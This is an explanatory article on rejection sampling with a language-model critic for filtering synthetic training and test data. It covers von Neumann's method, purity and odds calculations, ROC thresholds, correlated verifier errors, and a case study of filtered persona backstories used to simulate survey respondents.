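# Rejection sampling with a language-model critic: filtering generated text, and the risks of bias and circularity

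## How a language-model critic filters generated text

Rejection sampling with a language-model critic is a way to build a collection of machine-written text. One language model, the generator, writes many candidate texts. A second model, the critic (also called a judge, verifier or validator), compares each candidate with a written rule and accepts or rejects it. Sometimes the same model does both jobs in separate calls. Developers use the accepted set to train or test models, or to stand in for human survey respondents.

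Developers turned to generated text for training because human-made examples are scarce. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (Chowdhury, Zawad and Yan, 2026) attributes the scarcity to privacy limits, the need for experts and the cost of annotation. It lists Meta's Llama among the model families whose makers reported using synthetic data (the Llama 3 report dates from 2024). Generators make mistakes, and a model trained on those mistakes learns to imitate them, so developers began to filter the text. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering by a model's scores or verdicts as common practice in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant or an agent.

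Filtering this way is risky because the critic is itself a language model. It may overrate text from itself or its own model family, a tendency known as self-preference. The process may also become circular if developers check the critic's verdicts only against other verdicts that share its errors, or use such verdicts to feed the errors back into training. A dataset's scores can then keep rising without any improvement in its quality.

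### Classical rejection sampling

The name "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where the method uses random numbers from one distribution to produce random numbers that follow another. *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits* (von Neumann, 1961; first printed in 1951) describes the method for a target density f on the numbers between 0 and 1. The method uses a scaling factor a, small enough that a·f(x) never exceeds 1, and draws two numbers, X and Y, uniformly from the interval. If Y is at most a·f(X), it keeps X. Otherwise, it discards both and draws again. It keeps any given X with probability a·f(X), so the kept values are distributed in proportion to f.

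Suppose the target is f(x) = 2x, which makes large numbers more common than small ones. With a = ½, the rule keeps each X with probability X. Of 1,000 draws, about 500 fall below one half, and the rule keeps about 125 of them. It keeps about 375 of the 500 or so above one half. Three quarters of the kept draws therefore lie in the upper half, as the target specifies. The rule rejects half of all draws on average, and it rejects more when the target is more sharply peaked, because the fraction kept depends on the ratio of f's average to its maximum.

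Rejection sampling can also start from a non-uniform distribution. If the draws come from a density g, and f(x) ≤ M·g(x) everywhere for some number M, the method keeps each draw with probability f(x) / (M·g(x)). The chance of drawing x and then keeping it is g(x) · f(x) / (M·g(x)) = f(x) / M, which is proportional to f(x), so the kept draws follow the density f. On average, the method keeps one draw in M.

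### A verdict in place of a density

In text filtering, the generator serves as the proposal distribution g, but no one can write a formula for the target density f, such as the probability density of good exam questions. A language model judges the generated text instead.

Write p(y) for the probability that the generator produces text y from a given prompt, and c(y) for the probability that the critic accepts it. The survivors then follow

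q(y) = p(y) · c(y) / A,

where A is the acceptance rate, the sum of p(y) · c(y) over all possible texts. As arithmetic this is still von Neumann's method, and it delivers an exact sample from q. The trouble is that q is whatever the critic's verdicts make it. A critic that accepts every fluent text yields an exact sample of fluent text, whatever its developers meant by "good".

Von Neumann also avoided calculating f when he could. For a target curve shaped like a quarter circle, he tested whether X² + Y² exceeds 1, which was safe because it is algebraically equivalent to testing whether Y exceeds f(X). No such equivalence links a critic's verdict to the quality of a text, so developers have to measure how well the two agree.

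Most critics answer yes or no. If a critic always gives the same answer to the same text, c(y) is either 0 or 1, and the accepted texts keep the proportions in which the generator wrote them. If the generator writes one acceptable question nine times as often as another, the accepted set will tend to hold nine of the first for each of the second. A text that the generator never writes cannot appear in the accepted set. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), which built question-and-answer pairs on German law, describes its reviewer model as "strictly subtractive", meaning it can only discard candidates.

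### The loop

A run starts with a prompt to the generator. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants questions for a reading test and supplies this passage: "The Harrow Street bridge opened in 1931. It closed to cars in 1987 and now carries only bicycles and pedestrians." The generator writes two candidates in separate calls. Candidate A asks when the bridge closed to cars and gives the answer "1987". Candidate B asks why it closed to cars and gives the answer "Its deck had become too weak".

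The developer's program then sends each candidate to the critic, with the passage and an instruction such as this:

> You are checking questions for a reading test. You will see a passage, a question and an answer.
> 1. Does the passage contain everything needed to answer the question?
> 2. Is the answer correct according to the passage?
> 3. Is there only one reasonable answer?
>
> If you answer yes to all three, return ACCEPT. Otherwise return REJECT and name the point that failed.

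The critic returns "ACCEPT" for candidate A and, for candidate B, "REJECT: point 1. The passage gives the date of the closure but no reason for it."

The three numbered questions are the acceptance criterion, the critic's written rule for deciding. Criteria in real systems can be just as short. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026), a system for writing exam questions about time series, uses three yes-or-no questions and instructs its critic to return only the number 1 if every answer is "YES or MOSTLY YES". The word "mostly" is a policy choice that lets the critic accept borderline items. Other filters have the critic give a score, which is compared with a threshold. *Interlock* (2026), on agents that carry out long computer tasks, combines the two approaches by accepting a run if it passes every required criterion and also meets any separate quality threshold.

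After the critic's verdict, the program keeps the candidate, asks for a new one, or drops the item. In *SKT*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did all three while training agents to use written instruction packages, or "skills". When an attempt failed, the generator tried the task again without seeing the failed attempt or the critic's comments. The first attempt to pass went into the training data. If none passed within the allowed number of attempts, that pairing of task and generator contributed no data.

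Retries make reported yields hard to compare. The acceptance rate is the share of all candidates, including failed attempts, that the critic accepts. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* started with 31,777 candidates and kept 23,905, an acceptance rate of 75 per cent. Tan and colleagues kept 27,164 attempts for 32,000 combinations of task, generator and agent program, but the resulting 85 per cent is the share of combinations that had a kept attempt after all retries. If each attempt had a 30 per cent chance of passing, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵).

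Discarding whole candidates wastes a lot of generated text when each one is long. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that other researchers, using ordinary filtering, discarded about 61 per cent of the collected agent runs. In 20 runs read by hand for the paper, mistakes made up at most 24 per cent of the steps, even in failed runs. Its method therefore uses a critic to mark individual steps as fit or unfit for training. Chowdhury and colleagues use simple rules to check each solution while the generator is still writing it, and the program abandons a faulty one at once. Used alone, this cut the number of generated tokens (word fragments) by 11 to 77 per cent across five models and seven benchmarks.

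A critic can err by rejecting a good candidate or by accepting a bad one. The true acceptance rate is the share of good candidates it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of bad candidates it accepts. Purity is the share of accepted candidates that are good, which depends on both rates and on how many candidates were good to begin with. Estimating any of these requires knowing which candidates are good, so people usually judge a random sample of candidates, called a human-labelled sample.

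### Neighbouring methods

**Best-of-N selection** compares candidates with one another and keeps the highest-scoring one, whereas a rejection filter compares each candidate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a critic scores four answers to one prompt at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The filter keeps the first two answers, and best-of-four keeps only the first. If the scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the filter keeps none, but best-of-four still keeps the answer that scored 0.5. Many developers combine the two methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, took the highest-scoring answer among those above a threshold and discarded the prompt if none qualified. As a result, the terms overlap. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) uses "best-of-N" for drawing four reasoning traces per question, after which a critic rejects the poor ones, and describes both steps under the heading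 of rejection sampling.

In revision after critique, the generator receives the critic's objection and rewrites the text. CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), finds the quality on which a rejected answer scored lowest, passes the critic's note about it to the generator, and requests one rewrite, which the same critic then scores. This saves text that a filter would discard, but the generator now writes to address the critic's stated objections, so the formula for q no longer describes the result. Tan and colleagues used both methods in one project, repairing faulty tasks with feedback but resampling failed solutions without it.

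A more drastic form of help is to show the generator the right answer in advance and have it write the reasoning. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared this with rejection sampling for training a model to find security flaws in code. The model trained on filtered, unaided attempts succeeded about three times as often. The model trained on aided reasoning tended to cite flaws that were not in the code. GPT-OSS-120B was the default judge both for filtering the training data and for grading the test. It had the known flaw to compare with each time, which limits the effect of any error shared by both steps.

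That judge is halfway to an **exact check**, in which a program decides without a model's opinion. *Marathoner* (2026) kept an agent's run only if the result passed every unit test (a small program that compares actual with expected behaviour), which left 40,820 runs. An exact check produces the same result each time and is wrong only where the tests are wrong or incomplete. However, it needs a task with a checkable outcome, and no unit test can establish whether a question is ambiguous. Where both kinds of requirement apply, developers combine the checks. Tan and colleagues first required a perfect score on an executable test, then had a critic confirm that the agent had actually used each skill. In *Interlock*, the critic itself can open files and run verification scripts before it decides.

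Filtering produces a fixed set of texts that a model is then trained to imitate. Reinforcement learning instead uses the critic's scores to update the generator directly, and the generator writes new answers as it changes. Low-scoring answers also affect training, whereas a filter would discard them. The method that Li, Yu and Wang used compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If two of eight answers earn +1 and six earn −1, the accepted answers get a weight of about +1.73 and the rejected ones about −0.58, so training makes the rejected ones less likely.

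In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues used the same scoring rubrics to filter training answers and for reinforcement learning, testing both on one 14-billion-parameter model. The model scored 22.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training, 44.4 after training on filtered answers, 66.2 after reinforcement learning alone, and 69.3 after training on filtered answers followed by reinforcement learning. The two stages used different data, so the difference between 44.4 and 66.2 can't be attributed to the method alone.

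### What the survivors are for

Most accepted text is used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on selected examples. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained agents to give their helper agents access only to the tools and files they need. The model GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 records of such work, then judged them in a separate role and accepted 2,871, or 65 per cent. The most common fault, found in 895 records, was a wrong or incomplete result. The judge also found the agent's behaviour unnatural in 385 records, a fault that no unit test could detect. Models trained on a random selection of records performed worse than those trained on the judge's selection, so the judge's selection was informative even though the same model had generated the records.

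In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the critic has to run on little compute. For *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) turned web documents into more than a billion pairs of instruction and answer. A small judge model of 3.8 billion parameters scored the pairs from 1 to 5, and they kept those with 4 or more. Models trained with this filtering did better overall than models trained without it, most clearly on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where another language model picks the better of two answers. Part of the measured benefit therefore depends on agreement between two model judges.

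Researchers also use this generate-and-filter loop to write test questions. For *ToolSense* (2026), which measures what models know about software tools, one model call wrote each question and a second accepted or rejected it, leaving 496 multiple-choice and 500 yes-or-no questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests whether models decline questions they cannot answer, used a separate model as critic so that no model would judge its own questions. The researchers then read every unanswerable question themselves and dropped 21 malformed ones.

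Tan and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro as their critic and also as one of their four generators. They used the same pipeline to make their training tasks and a benchmark, SkillEval, which came from a separate pool of tasks. In all four pairings of trained model and agent program, scores rose more on SkillEval than on any of three outside benchmarks. Executable tests did the grading and the outside scores rose too, so the training had a real effect. But the outside gains are better evidence than the SkillEval gains, because tasks from one pipeline may resemble each other in ways that outside tasks do not.

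Social scientists use text accepted by a critic to simulate people. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) used a critic to screen invented life stories. They then gave the accepted stories to language models before asking the models survey questions. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) used the same procedure to simulate Democrats and Republicans.

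## How a critic's error rates determine what passes

The purity of an accepted set can be calculated from the share of good texts among the candidates (p), the critic's true acceptance rate (t) and its false acceptance rate (f).

### From error rates to purity

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 exam questions, 600 good and 400 bad, so p = 0.60. A lenient critic accepts 96 per cent of the good questions (576) and 75 per cent of the bad ones (300). It accepts 876 questions in total, of which 66 per cent are good. A strict critic accepts 80 per cent of the good questions (480) and 10 per cent of the bad ones (40). It accepts 520 questions in total, of which 92 per cent are good. The strict critic discards 120 good questions, compared with 24 for the lenient one, but a larger share of what it accepts is good because it accepts far fewer bad questions.

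The same count works for any rates. Good, accepted texts make up a share tp of all candidates, and bad, accepted texts make up a share f(1 − p), so

purity = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

This is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a candidate is good once the critic has accepted it.

The critic's effect is easier to see in odds, the ratio of good texts to bad ones. Before filtering, the odds are p/(1 − p), which is 600 to 400, or 1.5, in the example. Filtering keeps a fraction t of the good texts and a fraction f of the bad ones, so it multiplies the odds by t/f. The lenient critic multiplies them by 1.28, to 1.92, and the strict critic by 8, to 12. This multiplication rule is the central tool of *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theory of building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Laboratory medicine judges diagnostic tests by the same ratio, t/f. According to *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC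 diagram and reference values*, practitioners commonly consider only tests with a ratio of 3 or more for a positive diagnosis, which is higher than the lenient critic's 1.28.

Once t is fairly high, reducing false acceptances helps more than accepting more good texts. Halving the strict critic's f to 0.05 raises its ratio t/f from 8 to 16, whereas raising t from 0.80 to 1 raises it only to 10. A better generator also helps, since increasing p from 0.60 to 0.75 doubles the odds that a text is good before filtering. If t equals f, purity stays at p however many texts the filter rejects.

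Two critics can differ in these ways and still have the same accuracy. For example, a critic with t = 0.90 and f = 0.40 and another with t = 0.55 and f = 0.05 both have a balanced accuracy of 75 per cent (the average of the share of good texts accepted and the share of bad texts rejected). With p = 0.60, the first yields 77 per cent purity and the second 94 per cent.

When good candidates are rare, even a strict critic may not be enough. If only 5 per cent of candidates are good, the strict critic's factor of 8 raises purity to 30 per cent. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows the same problem in a study of how to divide a budget of repeated attempts among maths, code and proof problems. On the hardest set, using past results to choose which problem to try next raised the share solved from 14 to 27 per cent. Such gains persisted with a verifier that rejected 20 per cent of correct answers,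 but almost disappeared with one that accepted 5 per cent of wrong answers. False acceptances do more harm here because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones. If 2 per cent of attempts are correct, a 5 per cent false acceptance rate lets through about five wrong answers for every two correct ones.

### Why more candidates cannot raise purity

If the generator writes 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the strict critic accepts about 4,800 good ones and 400 bad ones. Both counts grow tenfold, so purity stays at 92 per cent. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes more generally that resampling against an imperfect verifier has an upper limit on accuracy, however large the computing budget. To raise that limit, developers have to improve the generator or the critic, or change how strictly the critic judges.

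More attempts do raise a different quantity, the chance that a given prompt ends up with a good text. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a program that draws N candidates and picks one at random from those accepted. If A is the acceptance rate, the chance of ending with a good text is

purity × (1 − (1 − A)^N).

The part in brackets is the chance that the critic accepts at least one candidate. For the strict critic, A is 0.52, so the result is 48 per cent with one candidate, 71 per cent with two and 90 per cent with five. The result cannot exceed 92 per cent, however many candidates are generated.

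Stroebl and colleagues measured this limit on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with unit tests. They used the original tests as the filter and a much larger set, HumanEval+, to check which accepted programs were correct. For several weaker models, accuracy would have stayed below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts. They also assigned a benefit of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with computing costs set to zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

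The same effect can lower the share of good texts in a dataset built with retries. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are easy, with 90 per cent of their candidates good, and half are hard, with 10 per cent good. The strict critic has the same error rates on both. With one candidate per prompt, it accepts 450 texts, of which 89 per cent are good. If the program keeps trying until every prompt has an accepted text, that share falls to 73 per cent, because the extra attempts go mainly to hard prompts, where fewer than half of the accepted texts are good. With at most five attempts per prompt, the share is 79 per cent. A cap on attempts, such as the one Tan and colleagues used, limits contamination as well as computation.

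### What strictness costs

The acceptance rate is the sum of the two accepted shares:

A = tp + f(1 − p).

If each candidate passes independently with probability A, the program needs 1/A candidates on average for each text it keeps. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* for drawing until the verifier accepts. The program needs 1.14 candidates per accepted text with the lenient critic and 1.92 with the strict one, and each candidate requires a call to the critic. Even with a perfect critic it would need 1.67, because 40 per cent of candidates are bad. The generator's mistakes therefore account for most of the extra candidates, beyond one per accepted text, that the program needs with the strict critic.

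Aksu gives the average number of candidates per prompt as (1 − (1 − A)^T)/A, where A is the probability that the critic accepts a candidate and T is the maximum number of attempts. With the strict critic and a limit of five attempts, the average is 1.87 candidates per prompt, and 97.5 per cent of prompts end with an accepted text.

A wrongly rejected text can usually be replaced by making another attempt, as Stroebl and colleagues point out, whereas a wrongly accepted text stays in the data. This applies only when another attempt is possible. Iyengar examined a model critic that scored patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, accepting only patches that scored at least 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. The critic had rejected some correct patches, and there were no others to replace them.

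### The distribution of accepted texts

Purity is the share of accepted texts that are good, but filtering also changes which texts appear and how often. In the earlier formula for the accepted texts, q(y) = p(y) · c(y) / A, p(y) is the generator's probability of writing text y and c(y) is the critic's chance of accepting it. The three numbers in the purity formula can be calculated from p(y) and c(y). The share p is the sum of p(y) over all good texts. The rate t is the average of c(y) over good texts, weighted by p(y), and f is the same average over bad texts. Summing q(y) over all good texts gives the purity formula again.

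The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far filtering has moved the distribution. It takes the ratio q(y)/p(y) for each text, which shows how much more common the text has become, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the accepted texts. Because q(y)/p(y) equals c(y)/A, the divergence is

KL(q‖p) = log(1/A) + Σ q(y) log c(y).

The probability c(y) is at most 1, so log c(y) is never positive and the divergence is at most log(1/A). If the critic always gives the same verdict on the same text, every accepted text has c(y) = 1, so the last term is zero and the divergence equals log(1/A). *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves this equality for yes-or-no filters.

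With base-2 logarithms, the limit is 0.19 bits for the lenient critic, 0.94 bits for the strict one, and 6.6 bits for a critic that accepts one candidate in a hundred. The actual divergence can be much smaller when verdicts are random. A critic that tosses a fair coin for each text accepts half of them, so the limit is 1 bit, but the divergence is zero because every text is equally likely to be accepted.

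The acceptance rate also limits how much more common filtering can make any feature, because the ratio c(y)/A is at most 1/A. A phrase found in 2 per cent of candidates can therefore appear in at most 3.8 per cent of the texts the strict critic accepts. At an acceptance rate of 1 per cent, the same phrase could appear in every accepted text, so a critic's preferences, good or bad, can shape the data much more when filtering is heavy.

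Kim and colleagues show that, for a deterministic critic, q is the closest distribution to the generator's, in KL divergence, among those that contain only accepted texts. But a model trained on accepted texts does not reproduce q exactly. In one of their examples, developers delete every text that contains the word "bad" and train on the rest. The trained model uses the word less often, but ordinary training never reduces the word's probability to exactly zero. Their method first trains the generator to produce more acceptable texts and then filters its output, so it still passes only accepted texts but rejects fewer candidates.

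### Thresholds and the ROC curve

When a critic gives scores, raising the acceptance threshold lowers both t and f, so the same critic can be made more or less strict. The table below shows this for a hypothetical critic that scores texts from 0 to 10, again with p = 0.60. Its first two thresholds match the lenient and strict critics above.

| Accepted scores | t | f | t/f | Purity | Candidates per accepted text |
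|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 66% | 1.1 |
| 7 or more | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 92% | 1.9 |
| 9 or more | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 97% | 4.0 |
| 10 only | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 97% | 8.1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with f on the horizontal axis and t on the vertical axis. Rejecting everything gives the bottom-left corner, where both rates are 0, and accepting everything gives the top-right corner, where both are 1. If a critic's scores are unrelated to quality, its curve follows the diagonal between these corners, and a useful critic's curve rises above that diagonal.

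On this plot, t/f is the slope of a straight line from the bottom-left corner to the chosen point. A steeper line means higher purity. As the threshold rises, the point moves towards the corner, and the line's slope approaches the slope of the curve itself at zero false acceptances. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this starting slope sets the limit of strict filtering. If the curve starts at the corner with slope m, purity approaches

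mp / (mp + 1 − p).

In the table, m is 20 and the limit is 97 per cent. Moving from "9 or more" to "10 only" doubles the number of texts that must be generated for each one kept. It does not improve purity, because the stricter threshold removes good and bad texts in equal proportion. A critic can do better only if its highest-scoring texts include a smaller share of bad ones. If some good texts score higher than every bad one, the curve starts above the corner, and a strict enough threshold reaches 100 per cent purity with a finite number of texts generated for each one kept.

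This starting slope is hard to infer from the rest of the curve. Dorner and colleagues prove that critics with the same results at lenient thresholds can perform very differently at strict ones. Even if the curve bends steadily downwards, so that stricter filtering never reduces purity, tightening the threshold further could bring either no gain or perfect purity. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves that the best possible scoring rule has a curve of this shape. Real critics may not have one. Dorner and colleagues found that the curve of one small Llama model bent upwards in places.

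Experiments on maths problems tested the theory, with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and critics. In the main set-up, each critic reasoned about an answer and scored it from 0 to 10 five times, and the program averaged the scores. For a few individual questions, the critics scored 1,000 answers per question, and the accuracy predicted from the resulting ROC curves closely matched the accuracy after filtering. Across the full GSM8K benchmark of school maths problems, critics with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy under light filtering but clearly different accuracy under stricter filtering, so a pilot that saved compute by using a lenient threshold would have missed the difference.

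Choosing the highest-scoring candidate has the same limit. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates grows, this best-of-N selection approaches the same accuracy as ever stricter filtering. When the curve bends steadily downwards, filtering is at least as accurate for the same average number of candidates. How reliably the highest scores identify correct answers also varies by task. Iyengar examined a score that combined the outputs of many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, picking the highest-scoring answer gave 86 to 93 per cent accuracy, compared with about 81 per cent when model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave about 43 per cent, compared with 46 to 49 per cent from a single judge call.

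Strict filtering depends most on the part of the curve that is hardest to measure. Suppose people label 1,000 candidates and find 400 bad, and the critic gives four of the bad ones a score of 10. The estimated f is 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 per cent. Even if t is known to be 0.20, purity could be from 92 to 99 per cent.

### When error rates vary between candidates

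These calculations assume that every good text has the same chance, t, of passing the critic, and that every bad text has the same chance, f. If these chances vary between texts, the purity formula still works for a given batch, provided t and f are averages for that batch. The formula can give wrong results when developers reuse those averages for other prompts, another generator or a second round of filtering.

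A critic's error rates vary with the problem and the generator. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and critics on 12 benchmarks. Critics recognised correct answers more often on easy problems, and they caught fewer of the errors that stronger generators made. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report one verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the generator improved, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. With t = 0.90 and p = 0.60, that change would reduce purity from 81 to 62 per cent, barely above the 60 per cent without filtering. A better generator would also raise p, which would offset some or all of the loss.

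Results on HumanEval show how the two changes can offset each other. Iyengar found that the benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that the accepted programs of stronger models were more often correct. Both findings can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time, a weak one 10 per cent, and the tests accept every correct program. With those false acceptance rates, 97 per cent of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88 per cent of the weak model's.

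For critics that give scores, resetting the threshold for each generator can solve part of the problem. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong answers from two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When the thresholds were reset so that 90 per cent of each generator's correct answers passed, only nine did, about as many as expected by chance. A threshold chosen for one generator may therefore be too lenient for another.

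Variation also means that repeated checks may not keep multiplying the odds. If the strict critic's errors were independent between passes, a second pass would multiply the odds by 8 again and raise purity from 92 to 99 per cent. But suppose the critic always misses the flaws in 40 of the 400 bad questions and always catches those in the other 360. The false acceptance rate is still 10 per cent, so the first pass gives the same result as before. On the second pass, all 40 get through again. If the critic's verdicts on good questions are just as consistent, purity stays at 92 per cent.

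Han (2026) models repeated checks with correlated errors in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Bad texts that pass one check tend to be those most likely to pass the next. In one calculation, half the candidates are good, and the critic accepts every good text and an average of 30 per cent of bad ones. Its verdicts on the same bad text have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3 per cent of the accepted texts are good, compared with 99.8 per cent if the errors were independent. If the critic always accepts some bad texts, this share stays below 100 per cent however many checks are added.

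Extra checks can reduce purity when good texts also differ in their chances of passing. Han gives an example in which the first check more than doubles the odds that a passing text is good, but later checks remove good texts faster than the remaining bad ones, and purity eventually falls towards zero. Han recommends adding a check with different weaknesses, such as a critic from another model family or a test that runs code, instead of repeating the same one.

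## What the critic is told to reject

A developer can give the critic a list of plain defects, such as a contradiction, a stray line of code or words from the wrong speaker, and have it reject only texts that contain one of them. Or the developer can have the critic rate each text's quality and reject any that it doesn't rate highly. Patel and colleagues used the second kind of rule, keeping instruction pairs that scored 4 or more out of 5.

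Telling a critic to reject defects produces a different collection from telling it to select good writing, even when both rules work as intended. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 life stories, of which 100 contain defects. Of the other 900, 300 are cheerful and tidy, and 600 are gloomy or rambling. A critic that rejects only the defective stories accepts all 900, a third of which are cheerful and tidy. A critic that looks for good writing might also reject the 100 defective stories, but accept 80 per cent of the cheerful and tidy ones (240) and 20 per cent of the rest (120). Two thirds of the stories it accepts are cheerful and tidy.

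An accurate defect rule gives every sound text the same chance of acceptance, so the sound texts keep their original proportions. A quality rule shifts those proportions toward the critic's taste. That may suit a developer who wants good answers for an assistant to imitate, but it works poorly for simulating survey respondents, because many real respondents are gloomy or ramble.

### Forty thousand invented lives

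Kang and colleagues chose a defect rule. They wanted language models to answer political surveys as particular invented people would, so they needed many varied life stories. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had already collected about 10,000 by giving models open-ended prompts such as "Tell me about yourself". They used base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Assistant models gave short, evasive answers in the same helpful voice. When Kang and colleagues tried assistant models, the stories tended to be about young professionals in or near the technology industry.

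The earlier method relied on people to find and remove bad stories, which limited its scale, and its one open question rarely produced a long story. Kang and colleagues replaced that question with a ten-question interview, taken in shortened form from the American Voices Project, an oral-history study. The first question asks for the person's life story from childhood onwards. The next four ask about a crossroads in life, important people outside the family, the neighbourhood and recent changes in routine. The last five ask about political views, race, health, vaccination, and depression or anxiety. For each question, the base model received all the earlier questions and answers. Interviews with all ten questions averaged about 2,100 words.

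Longer texts gave the models more chances to make mistakes. A narrator "born and raised in California" might later claim to have always lived in another state. Models also added credits for sound effects or lines of web-page code.

A second model, an assistant such as Gemini 2.0 or GPT-4o, therefore checked each answer. Its instructions were conservative. It was to reject only strict factual inconsistencies and text that obviously had no place in the interview. The appendix prints six yes-or-no questions for this purpose, which ask whether the answer:

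- contains comments by someone else
- contains code
- contains metadata or an editor's notes
- contains new questions
- is irrelevant or complete nonsense
- is in the third person or describes something other than a human

Several of the questions have exceptions. The speaker may quote a friend, and a note such as "(laughs)" may stay. A rambling answer passes if it still relates to the question.

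After a rejection, the program drew a new answer independently, without showing the generator the critic's objection. Redrawing one answer preserves more variety than discarding the whole interview. Suppose that half of the possible second answers contradict a complicated first answer, but only a tenth contradict a simple one. Discarding whole interviews would keep 50 per cent of the complicated first answers and 90 per cent of the simple ones. Redrawing the second answer until one passes keeps every first answer, although the second answers will be more orderly than the generator's unfiltered ones.

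Kang and colleagues state that current models can perform these checks "with high accuracy", but they don't report true or false acceptance rates. The appendix lists narrative consistency as one of two criteria, but none of the six printed questions is about whether an answer contradicts an earlier one, so readers cannot tell how the critic identified contradictions.

The stories suggest that the critic missed some defects. In one sample interview, the narrator writes "As mentioned earlier, I currently reside in New Jersey", but no earlier answer mentions New Jersey. In a count of common phrases in the generated stories, "nbsp;", a fragment of web-page code, appears 797 times. If the count covers the finished collection, as it appears to, the critic let through some of the code that its rules forbid. The count is not enough to calculate an error rate, because it does not show how many stories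 contained the fragment or how many such answers the critic rejected.

### The comparison with human answers

To test the filter, Kang and colleagues generated stories with and without the critic, gave them to the base model Mistral-Small, and asked it questions from a November 2018 survey of 533 Democrats and 520 Republicans. The survey asked how warmly people felt towards each party and how warmly they thought members of the other party felt. Kang and colleagues converted its sliding scale into five options, from "very cold" to "very warm".

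They compared the simulated and human answers by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. If 10 per cent of simulated people chose "cold" where humans chose "neutral", and all other answers matched, the distance would be 0.1 steps on the scale. With the critic, the distance fell by 41 per cent for Democratic personas and 54 per cent for Republican ones.

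These are large improvements. In the main results, Mistral-Small with the full method had distances of 0.078 for Democrats and 0.106 for Republicans. If the ablation used the same filtered stories, the unfiltered distances were about 0.13 and 0.23, both worse than the 0.102 and 0.138 that Mistral-Small achieved with the older, shorter stories. Longer interviews may therefore have helped only because filtering removed their defects.

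The ablation, which covers one survey and one model, measures the effect of the filter as a whole. The critic removed contradictions together with code, editor's notes and other stray text, so the benefit of each can't be separated. Kang and colleagues attribute the gain to the coherence of the life story, but cleaner text could explain some or all of it. They also did not test a rule that rejects text for poor quality, so the experiment does not show that a lenient critic works better than a demanding one.

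The measure is strong because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment of the stories. People gave the target answers years before the stories existed, and the distance between those answers and the simulated ones is simply calculated. If Kang and colleagues had instead asked GPT-4o to rate the stories for realism, a critic with a mistaken idea of realistic lives could have approved the stories and then rated them highly. That mistake would not by itself bring the simulated answers closer to the human ones. The measure still depends on a model in one way, because GPT-4o also identified traits stated in each story, such as age and party, which the program used to match stories to respondents.

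The comparison also penalises simulated people who are too much alike. In a separate survey about undermining democracy, Kang and colleagues tested a rival method in which GPT-4o answered in character. It came close to the human average on one measure, the gap between how willing Democrats thought Republicans were to subvert democracy and how willing Republicans said they were (0.460, against 0.445 among people). But judging by the reported effect sizes, which divide the gap by the spread of the answers, its answers varied only a little over half as much as people's did, which a check on averages alone would have missed.

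Three of the six researchers reused this approach to simulate behaviour in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*. Its critic rejected code, markup, factual inconsistencies and text that did not read as dialogue. One experiment was the dictator game, in which a player divides money with a stranger and tends to give more if the stranger belongs to the same party. In the 2014 human study, this favouritism averaged 0.67. The simulation gave 0.33 at first, 0.41 with a step called "consistency filtering", and 0.72 with both that step and a reminder of the year.

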